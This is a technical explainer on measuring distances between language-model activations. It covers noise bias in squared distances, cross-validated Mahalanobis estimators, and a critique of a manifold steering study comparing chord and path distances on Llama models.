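Averages over a limited number of activations contain random error, and squaring a difference turns this error into extra distance. Suppose the true means of two months differ by δ, and the researcher estimates them from n₁ and n₂ independent activations with within-value covariance Σ_W. The estimated difference is δ + e₁ − e₂, where the errors have mean zero and covariances Σ_W/n₁ and Σ_W/n₂. In the expected squared distance, the products of δ with the errors average to zero. A random vector e with mean zero and covariance C satisfies E[eᵀQe] = tr(QC), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Therefore

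E[estimated squared distance] = δᵀQδ + tr(QΣ_W)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For Q = Σ_W⁻¹, QΣ_W is the identity, which has trace d, so the bias is d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). With d = 4,096 and 100 activations per month, the bias is about 82, and two months with identical true means would appear about 9 standard deviations apart.

The next table applies this to a flat ring on which neighbouring months are truly 4 apart and opposite months 15.5 apart.

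| Activations per month | Neighbouring months | Opposite months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| No noise | 4.0 | 15.5 | 3.9 |

With few activations, noise pushes the months towards a regular simplex even when the covariance comes from separate data. Unequal sample sizes also add false structure. If one month has 20 activations and the others have 1,000, the bias is about 209 for every pair that includes the rare month and 8 for every other pair, so the rare month looks like an outlier. A month that occurs in more varied contexts than the others also looks like an outlier, because its covariance is larger.

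### Cross-validated distances

Neuroscientists met this problem when they compared patterns of brain activity. Their solution is to estimate the difference twice from independent data, A and B, and multiply the two estimates instead of squaring one:

δ̂_AᵀQδ̂_B

The errors in A and B are independent and average to zero, so the expected value is exactly δᵀQδ. With Q = Σ_W⁻¹, the estimate is the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, which *Representational models* calls the crossnobis estimator. It can be negative even though it estimates a squared distance. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that when the true distance is zero, the estimates fall symmetrically around zero. A small negative value is therefore no evidence of a difference.

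*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther et al., 2016) compares classification accuracy, correlation distance, and Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances in simulations and four brain-imaging data sets. The continuous measures were much more reliable than classification accuracy, and correcting for the noise covariance made all the measures more reliable. Walther and colleagues preferred the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance to classification accuracy and correlation distance, partly because its zero point has a clear meaning.

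Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, derived how much the estimate varies. They divide the data into M parts, multiply the difference in each part by the average difference in the others, and average the results. If v is the noise variance of one part's difference in each whitened coordinate, and Δ is the true distance, the variance of the estimate is

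4vΔ²/M + 2dv²/(M(M − 1))

For neighbouring months on the ring above, the true squared distance is 16. When each month's 100 activations are split into ten parts of ten, v is 0.2 and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The ordinary estimate of this distance averages 98.

Diedrichsen and colleagues estimate the noise covariance from the residuals after subtracting each condition's mean. To stabilise the estimate, they mix it with its own diagonal, giving the diagonal a weight of about 0.4 in brain imaging. For a language model, this would make the estimate depend on the coordinate axes, as in parallel analysis. Mixing in a multiple of the identity avoids that. Cross-validation works for any Q, so it removes the noise bias without favouring one metric.

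Later studies have chosen A and B to make the measure more selective. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* took A and B from different recording sessions, so that only differences present in both would count. A researcher studying months could take A from news articles and B from fiction to cancel any differences between months that depend on the type of text.

### Chord and path

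A distance on a manifold depends on both the matrix Q and whether you measure along a straight line or along the manifold. On a circle of radius 1, January and July are 2 apart in a straight line and 3.14 apart along the circle, with the same Q. Comparing Euclidean chords with Fisher path lengths changes both choices at once, so you can't tell which one made the difference.

Noise inflates path distance more as the points get closer together, because it adds the same amount to each step's squared length, however short the step. Suppose a path has a true length of 100 and noise adds 1 to the squared length of each step. The measured length is about 100 with 10 steps, 141 with 100 steps and 1,005 with 1,000 steps. A smooth curve that passes near the averages instead of exactly through them reduces this error.

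Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, showed why it matters whether steering follows a chord or the curved path. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with about the same mean and spread. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line between the ends of the curve made the predictions far too spread out near the midpoint, while following the curve kept their standard deviation much closer to 100.

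### The manifold steering study

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared chord and path distances with a model's outputs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which month comes four months after January. In two further tasks, they assigned arbitrary nouns to the points of a grid or a cylinder, and the model learned which nouns were neighbours from a random walk of 2,048 nouns.

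They fitted the activation manifold in three steps:

1. Take the activation at the last position of layer 28, a late layer, and keep its 64 leading principal components.
2. Average all activations for which the correct answer is the same. For the grid and cylinder, average those for the same point.
3. Draw a smooth curve or surface through the averages.

For the behaviour manifold, they averaged the output probabilities in the same groups, with all tokens unrelated to the task pooled into one category. They took the square root of each probability and fitted a curve or surface through the resulting points. The Euclidean distance between two of these points, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

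A seventh task used a small video model trained to predict the next frame of Mountain Car, a control problem in which a car builds up momentum to escape a valley. The feature was the car's position. The table shows how each activation distance correlates with path distance on the behaviour manifold.

| Task | Path distance between activations | Chord distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
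| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Car position in the video model | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Wurgaft and colleagues say that straight-line steering assumes a Euclidean geometry, and conclude that a different geometry fits better. But they also measure path length with the Euclidean inner product, adding up short Euclidean steps in the 64-dimensional space. The table therefore compares chords with paths under the same Q. This is good evidence that the manifolds bend, but it doesn't test the Euclidean inner product against any alternative.

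Order alone also explains much of the near-perfect correlations for letters and ages. On an open curve, the path length between two ages is the sum of the steps between them, so uneven steps largely average out. If the steps between the 91 ages alternated between 1 and 3 units on one curve and were all equal on the other, the correlation would still be about 0.9999.

In the video model, the curve folds back on itself, so the activations for the car at the wall are close to those for the car near the goal. They stay close under any Q that doesn't enormously stretch the small difference between them, so a moderate change of metric wouldn't correct the chord distances. The folding must be more severe than a simple loop, because points spread evenly around a circle cut open at one place would give a correlation of 0.63 rather than 0.06.

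The correlation of 0.99 for the video model is weaker evidence than it looks. The model outputs images, not probabilities of positions, so Wurgaft and colleagues constructed the probabilities themselves. They gave each position a score that falls with the Euclidean distance between the current activation and the average activation for that position, then applied a softmax. Both sides of the correlation therefore come from the same Euclidean distances. The construction also fails the reparameterisation test. The next part of the network receives these activations only through linear maps, so an invertible linear change to the activations, undone in those maps, could alter the position probabilities while leaving every predicted frame the same.

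The steering experiments use the model's actual outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues took pairs of values, such as Tuesday and Friday, and moved the activation from one value's average to the other's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Probability passed smoothly through the days in between along the curve, but jumped along the straight line. Outputs from straight-line steering were on average 2.8 times as far from the behaviour manifold as those from steering along the curve. In the video model, straight-line steering produced blurred or misplaced cars, while steering along the curve produced smooth movement.

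However, some of the 2.8 may come from another difference between the two methods. Steering along the curve replaced only the 64 leading components of the original activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation.

The researchers also worked backwards from outputs to activations. They started with a straight line and adjusted this activation path until its outputs followed the behaviour manifold. The resulting path for months matched the activation manifold with an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.32 for the straight line. The match for ages was far from complete, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

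### Behaviour as a standard for the metric

Agreement with outputs can count as evidence for a metric only if that agreement wasn't guaranteed. For a pullback metric it is guaranteed, because the metric defines the length of an activation path as the length of the output path it produces. Wurgaft and colleagues define a pullback metric from the Hellinger distance. For the same set of outcomes, it differs from the pullback Fisher metric only by a constant factor, since the Fisher length of a small step is √8 times its Hellinger length. Using outputs as the standard therefore amounts to choosing an output-based metric, which the other candidates can at best approximate.

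In the language tasks, where the answer is the next token, Euclidean length along the manifold at layer 28 roughly tracks the change in output. This is informative because the two could have differed. The study didn't compute whitened lengths, so it is unknown whether they would track the output too. Sums of ordered steps correlate easily, so several metrics might reach 0.99. Comparing only the steps between neighbours, such as the twelve steps around the ring of months, would separate the metrics better, because uneven steps couldn't average out.

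Picozzi found that output distances agree across models more closely than activation distances do, which makes outputs a convenient common standard. But disagreement with next-token outputs doesn't refute a metric if the model is storing the information for later use. Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise different means, and point out that the angles between probes describe how a value can be read out rather than where its activations lie. Outputs also depend on how later layers read an activation, so they are a more natural standard for readout than for the arrangement of the activations.

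A less circular test would choose Q using one kind of behaviour and judge it using another. For example, a researcher could fit Q to next-token probabilities on addition questions, then test whether its distances predict which months the model confuses in a different task, or how an intervention changes the text several tokens later. Euclidean, whitened and output-based metrics could all fail this test.
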